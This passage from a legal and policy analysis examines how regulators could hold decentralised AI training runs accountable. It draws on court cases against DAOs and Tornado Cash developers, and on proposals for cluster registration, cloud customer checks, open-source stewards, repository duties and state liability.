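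A default judgment is weak authority because nobody tests the plaintiff's facts. Orrick assumed that the CFTC's properly pleaded allegations were true, and he declined to adopt the "Findings of Fact" it had drafted. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes the judgment's limited value as a precedent. It also suggests that nobody defended the DAO in court because doing so would have tied them to it. The outside parties did argue against the CFTC on the legal question, but a district judge's answer does not bind other judges.

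### Members as partners: bZx and Lido

In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts.

Nineteen users of the bZx platform relied on this rule after a theft in November 2021. A hacker emailed a developer a malicious Word document, obtained his private key and took about $55 million in users' cryptocurrency, including $1.7 million from the nineteen. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the nineteen alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. They sued the DAO, its successor, both founders and four companies, claiming that all were partners in a business that had negligently failed to protect its users' money.

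In March 2023, Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* continue against both DAOs, Kistner and two of the companies. He dismissed the claims against Bean and the other two companies but left the plaintiffs free to try again. According to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, Burns was apparently the first judge to consider a DAO's status under state law in any depth.

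Kistner had said on a public call that when regulators asked the project to comply, there would be nothing to do "because we've given it all to the community". Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that Burns was especially critical of this remark and said courts would treat a project attempting such evasion as a general partnership. The defendants also argued that users had always kept custody of their own money. Burns thought that made no difference, because one developer's key had given the hacker access to all the funds on two of the three blockchains the platform used.

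In *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023), Goodwin took the ruling to mean that everyone with a voting token was responsible for the losses. Dechert warned against hasty conclusions, because at this stage a judge must accept the plaintiffs' account and decide only whether the claim is plausible. Dechert's reading is safer, since Burns did not find that any particular token holder owed anything.

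A later case drew a narrower line. Lido lets people lock up cryptocurrency to help run the Ethereum blockchain in return for payment. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in spring 2023 and sold them at a loss that June, according to *Amended Complaint, Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). He claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities and sued the DAO and four investors, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, which had filed briefs in the Ooki case. A company called Dolphin CL appeared in court, but only "with respect" to Lido, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025).

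Lido argued that it was autonomous software, which nobody could sue (Midpage, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*). That was hard to reconcile with Samuels's allegation that more than 70 employees managed its operations (Dynamis LLP, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*). In November 2024, the court held that he had adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership. Three investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly Digital Management, could be partners because he alleged that they had helped to run it. The court dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, from the case because he had not alleged that it took part in governance (Winston & Strawn, *DAOs Watch Out*, 2024).

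An investor who holds tokens but never helps to govern might be a partner on Goodwin's reading of *Sarcuni*, but probably not under the approach in *Samuels*. Both rulings decided only which claims could go ahead, not who was liable.

### Tornado Cash: software that nobody could change

Ooki DAO's members could still change their platform, but parts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who is paying whom on Ethereum, could not be changed by anyone. A user deposits a fixed amount in a shared pool and receives a password, then uses it to withdraw the same amount to a different address. When many people use the pool, outsiders cannot tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. One user wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without becoming a target for Russian hackers, while North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money.

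The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022 under a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The listing covered at least twenty smart contracts that nobody could alter or remove, including the pools. The developers could originally update the pools, but they gave up that power in 2020 in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. They then created a DAO, which could vote on new projects and some optional features but had no power over the pools.

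Six users challenged the sanctions. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that property has to be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others from what they own. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money after the sanctions. The Treasury pointed out that its regulations define property to include contracts and services of any kind. Willett answered that everything on the Treasury's list was something a person could own, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Fights for Acquittal in Court* reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

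Willett's ruling does not extend to software that somebody can still change, because its developers could obey sanctions by disconnecting it. He also did not decide whether the Treasury could treat Tornado Cash as an entity run by its DAO, as the lower court had held.

This reasoning would do little to protect a training run. The pools work without anyone managing them, whereas a run needs chips, electricity and training text every day, and someone owns or controls each of these. Published weights are more like the pools, because nobody can recall them. But a licensing law could apply to the act of training, so the state would not have to prove that anyone owned the model.

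### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors could charge Roman Storm, a developer who helped build the Tornado Cash pools, without having to show that anyone owned them. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, lists three charges of conspiracy: to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate the sanctions law. In August 2025 the jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two.

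Federal law makes it a crime to run, control or own a money transmitting business that lacks a required state licence or federal registration. The same offence covers a business that moves money its operator knows comes from crime, even if the business is licensed. Prosecutors dropped the registration part of the charge before Storm's trial and relied on the movement of criminal money. Despite the name of the offence, his conviction therefore does not rest on a missing licence, and it is weak evidence of how courts would treat someone who trained a model without one.

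The conviction may be overturned. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient, and she heard arguments in April 2026. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, had warned that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. By late August Failla had not ruled and had postponed his retrial on the other two charges until 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Congress may also change the law, since a bipartisan bill from February 2026 would protect software developers from some prosecutions.

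The verdict is consistent with the *Van Loon* ruling. After the developers lost control of the pools, they kept building tools around them. One was a registry of relayers, intermediaries who pay a user's transaction fee so that the payment does not reveal the user's identity. The registry passed fees to token holders who had locked up their tokens, and Willett describes it as software that somebody could still change. Prosecutors could point to such work even though nobody could alter the pools.

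### Legal forms for DAOs

A DAO can avoid much of this uncertainty by taking a legal form. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions two American laws for this purpose, Wyoming's on DAO limited liability companies and Utah's DAO Act. A Wyoming DAO company needs a registered agent in the state who can accept legal papers, and its members are not normally liable for its debts. Under the Wyoming law as enacted in 2021, software could manage such a company only if somebody could still update it, so a group that relied entirely on programs like Tornado Cash's pools would not have qualified.

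In 2024 Wyoming created a legal form called the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. It is legally separate from its members, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued, and members are not liable for its debts just because they belong to it. It needs at least 100 members and a common non-profit purpose. It may run a business and pay members reasonably for their work, but it cannot distribute its profits to them.

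BigScience, with over a thousand participants, would have had enough members for this form. Covenant-72B might not have, since Lidin and colleagues could confirm only about 70 network identifiers. The form would also suit a volunteer project better than the network Pluralis wants to build, because that network's contributors would expect an income. A smaller volunteer group could incorporate as an ordinary non-profit, as EleutherAI did.

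Either Wyoming form would give a regulator a licensee, but that licensee could be a shell, like the new legal body that a university consortium might create. Either form would also protect the members' own money, so they might be less likely to press for a training run to stop.

### What made people reachable

The plaintiffs and prosecutors used several kinds of connection between a person and a project. Most have an equivalent in a pooled training run.

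| Connection | How it mattered in court | Nearest equivalent in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Ooki DAO's members controlled the platform by voting, and three investors allegedly helped to govern Lido | Votes on the design, the data or the choice of validator |
| Keys | A bZx developer's key gave access to users' funds | The power to merge updates, admit machines or change the network's software |
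| Fees | Ooki DAO collected fees from users in a common treasury | Payment in tokens, or a share of the model's income |
| A website | The CFTC served papers through it and then had it shut down | A project page, chat server or storage account |
| A known name | Kistner, Storm and Lido's investors | The company behind the run, or the authors of its technical report |

Samuels and the bZx users were able to sue founders, companies and investors largely because they already knew those parties' names. The CFTC won a judgment against Ooki DAO without identifying its members, but that judgment ordered only the DAO to pay.

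Investigators can sometimes identify an anonymous person themselves. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog, another service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable. Contributors who take payment in tokens also leave a record on a blockchain. Investigators could try to trace it to an exchange that records its customers' names, although they would rarely spend that much effort on the owner of a single server.

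### Someone who only lends computing power

No court appears to have decided whether people who pool computers to train a model form an association or a partnership. Any answer is therefore an inference from the blockchain cases, and it depends on what contributors do besides supplying computers.

Someone who ran one server for Covenant-72B would have a good defence against a claim of partnership. The contributor had no say over the design or the data and held no key to the project. Robot Ventures was in a similar position, since it had invested in Lido but allegedly took no part in governing it. The contributor's tokens also look like payment for a service, and California's partnership law does not presume that people are partners when they receive a share of a business's profits as pay for their work. Unpaid volunteers have a simpler defence, because a partnership has to be a business for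 profit.

The defence gets weaker if the payment includes voting rights. The bZx platform gave voting tokens to people who lent it cryptocurrency, much as a training network might give them to people who lend it chips. A contributor who used such tokens to help choose the next model would take part in governance, like the three investors who remained defendants in the Lido case. On Goodwin's broader reading of *Sarcuni*, just holding the tokens might be enough. Pluralis's plan carries the greatest risk, because its contributors would own the model together and share its income, which is close to the definition of a partnership.

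A court could more easily call a training project an unincorporated association. The 30 contributors to INTELLECT-1 each applied to join a named project with a stated goal, which looks like mutual consent for a common purpose. They might object that training without a required licence is not a "lawful" purpose, but Orrick applied the definition to Ooki DAO even though its platform, as the CFTC described it, was also unlawful. The consequences for each contributor could still be mild if the court ordered only the group to pay, as in the Ooki case.

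Criminal liability could extend to more people. At Storm's hearing in April, one prosecutor implied that anyone whose money had mixed with criminal money in Tornado Cash might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. The pools hid criminal money better when more people used them, so even honest users helped criminals. Similarly, every server in a training run helps to produce the model. If unlicensed training became a crime, prosecutors might charge contributors with conspiracy, but they would have to prove that each one knew about the plan and agreed to it. A warning in the project's chat channel might help to show that a contributor knew, if there was evidence that they had read it.

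Lawsuits like these may also be too slow to stop a training run. The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 and got its judgment more than eight months later, whereas INTELLECT-1 took six weeks to train and Covenant-72B about three months. A judge can grant a temporary order much sooner, but only if the regulator learns of the run in time and knows whom to name.

### Judgments across borders

Orrick had to establish that an American court had power over a group with no home address. The commodities law allows a plaintiff to serve papers anywhere in the United States, so he asked whether the DAO had enough contact with the country as a whole. The DAO offered its platform to Americans, some members had voted from the United States, and the founders had acted for it or promoted it from there. A pooled training run with American contributors and users might meet the same test under a similarly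 worded federal licensing law.

An American court's authority over the group does not extend to members' money abroad. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce another state's fines, so the CFTC could not count on them to collect its penalty. A private award of damages has a better chance of being enforced, but a foreign court would usually check whether the defendant had a sufficient connection with the American court and proper notice of the case. A contributor in Berlin whose only notice was a message in a chat box could dispute both.

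Partnership law offers plaintiffs a way around this difficulty, because they can collect the full damages from a partner in their own country. Robot Ventures, for example, is based in San Francisco, according to Samuels's complaint. If courts treated the contributors to a training run as partners, an American contributor might have to pay for harm caused mostly by foreigners. Americans would then probably stop contributing while the run continued without them.

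For criminal charges, the location of the accused matters most. Storm stood trial in New York without Roman Semenov, a Russian co-founder whom American prosecutors had indicted with him. Dutch authorities arrested a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, under their own law. American agents were able to arrest Sterlingov, a Russian and Swedish citizen, in 2021 because he had flown to Los Angeles. A country can also ask for extradition, but most treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A contributor who stayed in a country without a comparable offence would therefore face little risk from an American charge of unlicensed training.

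## Placing the duty on someone other than the developer

A regulator that cannot identify a project's developer may still be able to identify the owner of a server, the foundation that supports the software, the company that stores the files, or the government of the country where the machines are. Lawmakers could place duties on any of these, alongside a developer's licence or instead of one.

### Owners of large chip clusters

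Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present a draft treaty with a detailed plan for regulating hardware. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want states to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

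The draft sorts training runs by compute.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Under the treaty, Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1, BLOOM and Covenant-72B would all have needed approval. The larger Apertus model used about six times the maximum permitted training compute. Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. For Apertus, that limit is about a twentieth of the further training that would make someone a new provider under the EU's guidelines.

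To get approval, a government would send the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing and be physically present at the training facility. Covenant AI could have handed over its code and data, but it had no facility for the inspectors to visit, only servers belonging to people it had not approved.

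The draft's rules on chips would apply directly to those people. Every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips would have to be in a facility that the government has declared to the technical body. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of its clusters, listing the type, number and location of the chips, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Owners could keep their chips, although some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

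Sixteen H100s perform 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Lidin and colleagues expected each contributor to Covenant-72B to have at least eight B200 chips, which exceed both figures. Lenovo Press gives the B200's 16-bit speed as 2,250 trillion operations per second, or 18,000 trillion for eight, and NVIDIA lists 1,440 gigabytes of memory for a server with eight of them.

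| | Trillion operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit | 15,824 | 1,280 GB |
| Covenant-72B contributor (eight B200s) | 18,000 | 1,440 GB |
| INTELLECT-1 server (eight H100s) | 7,912 | 640 GB |
| Home computer with one large gaming card | well under 1,000 | 32 GB |

A typical Covenant-72B contributor would probably have had to declare the server, because it exceeded both limits by more than a tenth. A home computer would fall far below both. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly because few individuals own sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of this size would also need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

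The limit can also apply to chips in different buildings, because the draft treats chips as a cluster if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". INTELLECT-1's servers would count as one cluster under this definition, and so would the machines that trained Pluralis-8B. The Pluralis-8B run averaged about 8,900 trillion operations per second over 40 days. Its machines must have exceeded the limit together unless they achieved more than 56 percent of their rated speed, which is unlikely over home internet connections.

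This part of the definition closes a gap, but it makes a contributor's legal position depend on how many other people join. Someone with one gaming card could lawfully join a small run and be part of an undeclared cluster a week later because the network had grown. The owner might not know how large it had become. Only the coordinator would know, so a government would have to make the coordinator count the machines and refuse new ones at the limit, which would mean regulating the developer again. A network spread over many homes could not be in a declared facility, so in practice the draft would ban it.

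Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect considerable difficulty below 100. To find the hardware, governments could use sales records, reporting laws and interviews with data-centre technicians. New chips are easier to track because NVIDIA designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, so inspectors could record them at the factory.

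A fixed limit would also weaken over time. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. To keep up, the technical body would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and to an ordinary gaming card a few years later. Scher and colleagues say monitoring consumers' computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, and instead propose restricting research into better training methods. Their draft also has a list of approved techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP, and the technical body could leave methods such as DiLoCo off it.

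### Detecting runs that use scattered hardware

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that distributed training can weaken rules that assume advanced models require large, detectable clusters. The paper recommends five countermeasures:

- **Whistleblowing:** people who know of an illegal run report it. This should work well for projects that recruit strangers, since anyone in the chat channel could do so.
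- **Chip tracking:** the authorities record who buys chips and where they go.
- **Forensic accounting:** investigators follow the money spent on hardware, electricity and rented servers. In a network that pays contributors, they could also follow the tokens.
- **Compute limits for clusters:** owners need to register any cluster above a certain speed.
- **Memory limits for clusters:** owners need to register any cluster above a certain amount of memory, even if it is slow.

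Contributors to a run like Covenant-72B need enough memory for the whole model and the working data used to train it. A memory limit would have less effect on a run like Pluralis-8B, where each machine holds only one stage of the model.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be enough, and considers what governments could do if it isn't. They could lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although competent adversaries might avoid detection. Or they could give the job to intelligence agencies. These measures are better suited to finding a secret military project than a volunteer group with a public website, and everyone would lose some privacy.

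The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller rejects the whole approach. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper treats this as the strongest sceptical position. It adds that frontier training runs could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

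The draft treaty shows that governments would not need total control today. It leaves out nearly every computer in private hands and focuses on expensive chips from a handful of suppliers. This approach works well for contributors with eight B200s each but poorly for the gaming cards that trained most of Pluralis-8B. Mueller's objection will be stronger if such cards become sufficient for dangerous models.

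### Cloud providers and their customers

A contributor who rents a server has nothing to register, but the cloud provider knows who pays the bill. Lawmakers could require providers to verify the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, as banks do when someone opens an account. These are often called know-your-customer checks.

Ball pointed out that a developer could split a training run among providers to stay below the limit at each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to dividing a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid having it reported. Kryś and colleagues think providers might detect a split run if they shared information, based on how much data a customer's machines exchange and which internet addresses they contact. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly.

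Pooled training runs fall below such thresholds even when no one is trying to evade them. Anyone who rented a server for Covenant-72B would have sent the server's results to Cloudflare's storage service, as many ordinary customers do, so the company renting out the server could not easily have identified the other machines in the run.

More simply, a provider could require anyone renting a server with eight data-centre chips to say whether the server will join a shared training run and, if so, which one. The provider would pass the answer to a regulator, who could add up the declarations for each project. Most contributors to an open project have no reason to lie, and anyone who lied could lose their account. The regulator would learn roughly how large the run was and which countries the contributors were in, even if the organiser knew them only by their cryptographic keys.

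Such a rule would miss people who own their hardware, providers in countries without the rule, and anyone willing to give a false answer. It would also affect many businesses that rent a single server for unrelated work. Cloud companies would object to showing their customer lists to competitors. Banks have the same concern, and banking laws address it by requiring them to report suspicious transactions to a government unit instead of to one another.

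Customer checks are useful even if developers don't need a licence, but on their own they only provide names. To end a training run, a regulator would still need a law that made taking part unlawful, or the power to order the provider to switch off the servers.

### Stewards of open-source projects

Free software has long had the same problem as volunteer-made models. Hundreds of people may contribute to a program that businesses depend on, without any of them being responsible for it. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets cybersecurity requirements for software and connected devices, created the legal role of open-source software steward for this situation.

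OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) quotes the definition of a steward, which must be a legal person other than the product's manufacturer. Its purpose must include giving systematic, sustained support to the development of specific free and open-source products intended for commercial activities, and it must ensure that those products remain viable. OpenSSF, a software security foundation within the Linux Foundation, offers itself as an example because it supports the Sigstore project. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, lists foundations, non-profits and companies among the possible stewards and notes that many questions remain about their responsibilities.

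The European Commission describes the steward's rules as "light-touch". They are much lighter than a manufacturer's:

| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Make a product that meets the Act's security requirements | Have a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities |
| Reports | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | The same, with limits that depend on the steward's role |
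| CE marking (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules) | Required | Not allowed |
| Administrative fines | Up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover | None |

BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software* is the source for the fines, and OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* is the source for the ban on CE marking. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, the article on stewards' duties applies from 11 December 2027. It requires the steward to document its policy verifiably. The policy should also reflect the steward's legal and organisational arrangements, so a small foundation does not have to copy a large company.

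Stewards face no fines, but they must cooperate with the authorities, who can order a steward to correct a failure, as Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act.

A similar role for AI would suit several hard-to-license projects. Hugging Face supplied BigScience with engineers and infrastructure, so it could have been BLOOM's steward even if everyone agreed that BigScience was the developer. Open Athena could be the steward of Marin. If Pluralis built a network and stopped operating it but kept maintaining the software, it might be a steward too. Someone who only lent a server would have no duties, like someone who contributes a few lines of code.

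Lawmakers could not just apply the existing Act. It defines software as computer code, and it is doubtful that a file of weights qualifies. Even if it did, the Act is meant to keep attackers out of products, and a model that is perfectly secure against them can still help its user make a weapon.

A steward must also be a legal person. OpenSSF takes this to mean a person or a legal organisation, but EU laws normally call a human being a "natural person", and the Cyber Resilience Act uses "natural or legal person" for manufacturers. An individual therefore probably cannot be a steward. If so, neither EleutherAI before 2023 nor the two men who made GPT-J would have had a steward unless a company or university had taken on the role.

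Critics of licensing could welcome stewards as a way to keep volunteer projects alive. People worried about catastrophic risk would object that a steward that cannot be fined has little reason to take costly precautions. But stewards usually provide support voluntarily and can withdraw it. If Hugging Face had faced a large fine for the conduct of a thousand BigScience participants, it might not have contributed its engineers, and the regulator would have had no one to contact about the project.

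That reply is convincing for models of BLOOM's size. Above some level of compute or tested ability, the possible harm would justify fines as well, at least for failures within the steward's control. The heavier duties would probably drive some stewards away, so a regulator would have to choose between a weak steward and no steward for a dangerous project. It could avoid the choice by forbidding runs above that level unless an organisation agreed to take responsibility for them, which would in effect make the steward a licensee.

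### Repositories and storage services

Nearly every project described so far has relied on a few companies to store and distribute its files. BLOOM, GPT-J and Covenant-72B, for example, are all on Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act does not treat such hosts as providers, but a separate law could give them duties of their own.

The simplest duty for a hosting service would be to remove a model on an official order. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content, and a host that acts promptly once it knows of such content is normally not liable for it. If a law made it illegal to distribute the weights of an unlicensed model, this procedure could apply to them. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users upload, so a host such as Hugging Face would not have to inspect every file for unlicensed models.

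A stricter rule would require repositories to ask for a licence number before publishing any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Hadfield's registration scheme would have commercial buyers make a similar check. A repository could count a model's parameters from its files, but it could not tell how much text the developers had trained it on, so it would have to rely on the uploader's statement of the compute used. A regulator could punish a false statement.

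The check would work best for a model like Pluralis-8B, which no contributor held in full. By contrast, any active contributor to Covenant-72B could have uploaded the model to a foreign website or shared it directly with other users. The main repository would still matter, because many people look for models only there.

Storage services could be more useful during training. Lidin and colleagues required each contributor to Covenant-72B to upload its results to its own Cloudflare storage account, partly so that contributors' machines did not have to connect to each other directly. Every participant could see where the accounts were, and the validator had the credentials to read them. Contributors then downloaded the selected results from one another's accounts.

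An investigator could therefore have joined the network, listed the accounts and asked Cloudflare who held them. Cloudflare would have had trouble picking out the uploads by volume alone, because each contributor uploaded only about 2 gigabytes per round with the compression Covenant AI used, and ordinary backups can be just as large and regular. With the list, Cloudflare would not have needed to detect the uploads, so a duty to identify account holders and respond to official requests would have been enough.

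A duty on storage companies would miss projects whose machines communicate directly. INTELLECT-1's servers, for example, exchanged results over a private network without using a storage company. Projects could also move to a storage service in another country, and probably would after the first successful order.

The more serious objection is that lawful users could lose their work. A company that fears a penalty will tend to delete anything doubtful. A small research group could lose years of checkpoints because an automated system mistook its experiment for part of an illegal run, and it may not have the money to contest the deletion. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring an order that names the account, giving the owner a quick appeal, and making the company preserve the files in the meantime. These safeguards would delay enforcement, though a few days would matter little in a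 three-month run.

None of this would reach a blockchain such as Bittensor, since no single company stores it. The companies that exchange its tokens for ordinary money are easier to find. Ordering them to stop handling payments for an unlicensed training run might discourage contributors who take part for income, but would not affect volunteers.

### States that answer for private projects

International law has a precedent for private activities that could harm other countries. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible to other states for what their companies and citizens do in space (United Nations, 2002). Under Article VI, the activities of non-governmental entities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State", so a company that wants to launch a satellite must get a government's permission.

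The treaty does not specify which state is the "appropriate" one, and this would be hard to decide for a training run. INTELLECT-1 had an organiser in one country, servers in five and contributors who may have been citizens of others. Liability under the treaty does not depend on choosing one state, because Article VII holds liable for damage any state that launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. Under a 1972 convention, states that launch an object jointly are each liable for all of the damage.

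An equivalent rule for AI could hold liable the organiser's home state and every state with servers in the training run. Each would then have a reason to find out what its residents were helping to train. A cautious government might ban all contributions to foreign projects, since a single server could expose it to a claim for the full damage. Dividing liability in proportion to the computing power each state supplied would be fairer, but the injured state would have to pursue several governments to recover its losses.

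Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it wherever it goes. If each pooled training run had a state of registration, contributors would know whose rules applied and regulators would know which government to contact. But projects could choose the most lenient state, as shipowners have done for decades, and the registering state could not switch off a server in another country without that country's help.

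A duty like the one in Article VI would be harder to apply to AI training than to space. Other countries can see a rocket launch and track a satellite, but a server training a model in a rented rack looks like any other server. A government cannot authorise an activity it does not know about, so it would depend on cluster registration, customer checks or an honest organiser to learn of the training. Millions of people can also have copies of the same weights at once, and there is no original for the state to keep under its control, as there is with a satellite.

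Scher and colleagues also rely on states. Their draft obliges each government not to permit prohibited training by anyone within its jurisdiction, and to report and halt any it discovers. For sales of small numbers of chips, the draft requires only reasonable efforts. Governments would accept that standard more readily than full responsibility for whatever an anonymous resident does with a gaming card, though a careless government could use it as an excuse.

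### Certifying jurisdictions

A treaty can impose duties on states, but it needs some way to make them comply. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". It would check whether a country's rules for civilian AI met international standards and whether the country enforced them.

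Certified states would use trade to press other countries to become certified. They would ban imports of goods that had used AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chain, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that both bans could be conditions of certification, so each new member would add to the pressure on those outside. A few major states could begin without the rest. AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes would be exempt.

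The model comes from existing organisations that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. One of them, the Financial Action Task Force, reviews countries' laws against money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose laws have serious weaknesses. Foreign banks may then treat customers from a listed country with suspicion, even those who have done nothing wrong.

Pressure on a country still works when a pooled training project can't be effectively pressured directly. Covenant AI had no sales to lose, but a country where many of its contributors lived could lose access to chips and export markets, which would give that country a reason to make them register or stop. The international organisation would not need to know who the contributors were.

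The import ban is less convincing. A customs officer cannot tell from a shipment of machine parts whether a designer used a particular model. Even with full records of model use, it would be hard to assign Covenant-72B to a country, because its contributors' locations are unknown. A manufacturer in a certified country could also download the same weights for free. Controls on chip exports would avoid these problems because chips are physical objects with few suppliers.

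Trager and colleagues would have the organisation judge a country's regulation and enforcement. A country that registered large clusters, checked cloud customers and acted on foreign requests could remain certified even if some contributors escaped notice. This addresses the objection that certification unfairly punishes a whole country for the behaviour of a few residents, as it would if one undeclared server could cost a country its certificate. The United States and China are harder cases because other countries depend on them too heavily to shut out their goods. Certification would therefore bind them only if they wanted it to.

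### Which duties still need a licensee

Trager and colleagues describe their plan as extending a system of standards, licensing and liability to the global level. A certified state might therefore have to license its developers, and would then face all the difficulties of identifying them. Several of the other duties would not depend on identifying a developer.

| Duty | Who carries it | Is a licensed developer still necessary? |
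|---|---|---|
| Register a large cluster | The owner, through the state | No |
| Get approval for a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state, with code and data from the organiser | Yes, or at least an organiser who can supply them |
| Check cloud customers | The cloud provider | No |
| Support secure development and report incidents | The steward | No, because the steward takes over a lighter version of the role |
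| Ask for a licence number before publishing weights | The repository | Yes |
| Remove files or close accounts on an order | The repository or storage service | No |
| Authorise and supervise private training | The state | Yes |
| Keep national rules up to an international standard | The state | Only if the standard requires licences |

Server owners, cloud providers and storage companies could help a regulator discover a training run and interrupt it, but they could not assess it. The owner of eight B200s does not know what abilities the finished model is likely to have, and a storage company such as Cloudflare knows less. Assessing a run requires the people who choose the model's design and data. For Covenant-72B, those people worked at Covenant AI.

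A regulator could use the other duties to get the organiser to apply for a licence. If owners of large clusters could lend them only to licensed runs, Covenant AI would have had to apply or do without most of its contributors. Each owner would need to check one public register before joining, which is far less work than assessing the model. The rule would be weaker against a project like Pluralis-8B, which recruited people with gaming cards, because those people would have no cluster to register. To cover them, the rule would have to forbid joining an unlicensed run, and the authorities would have to decide how much effort to spend finding people who ignored it.
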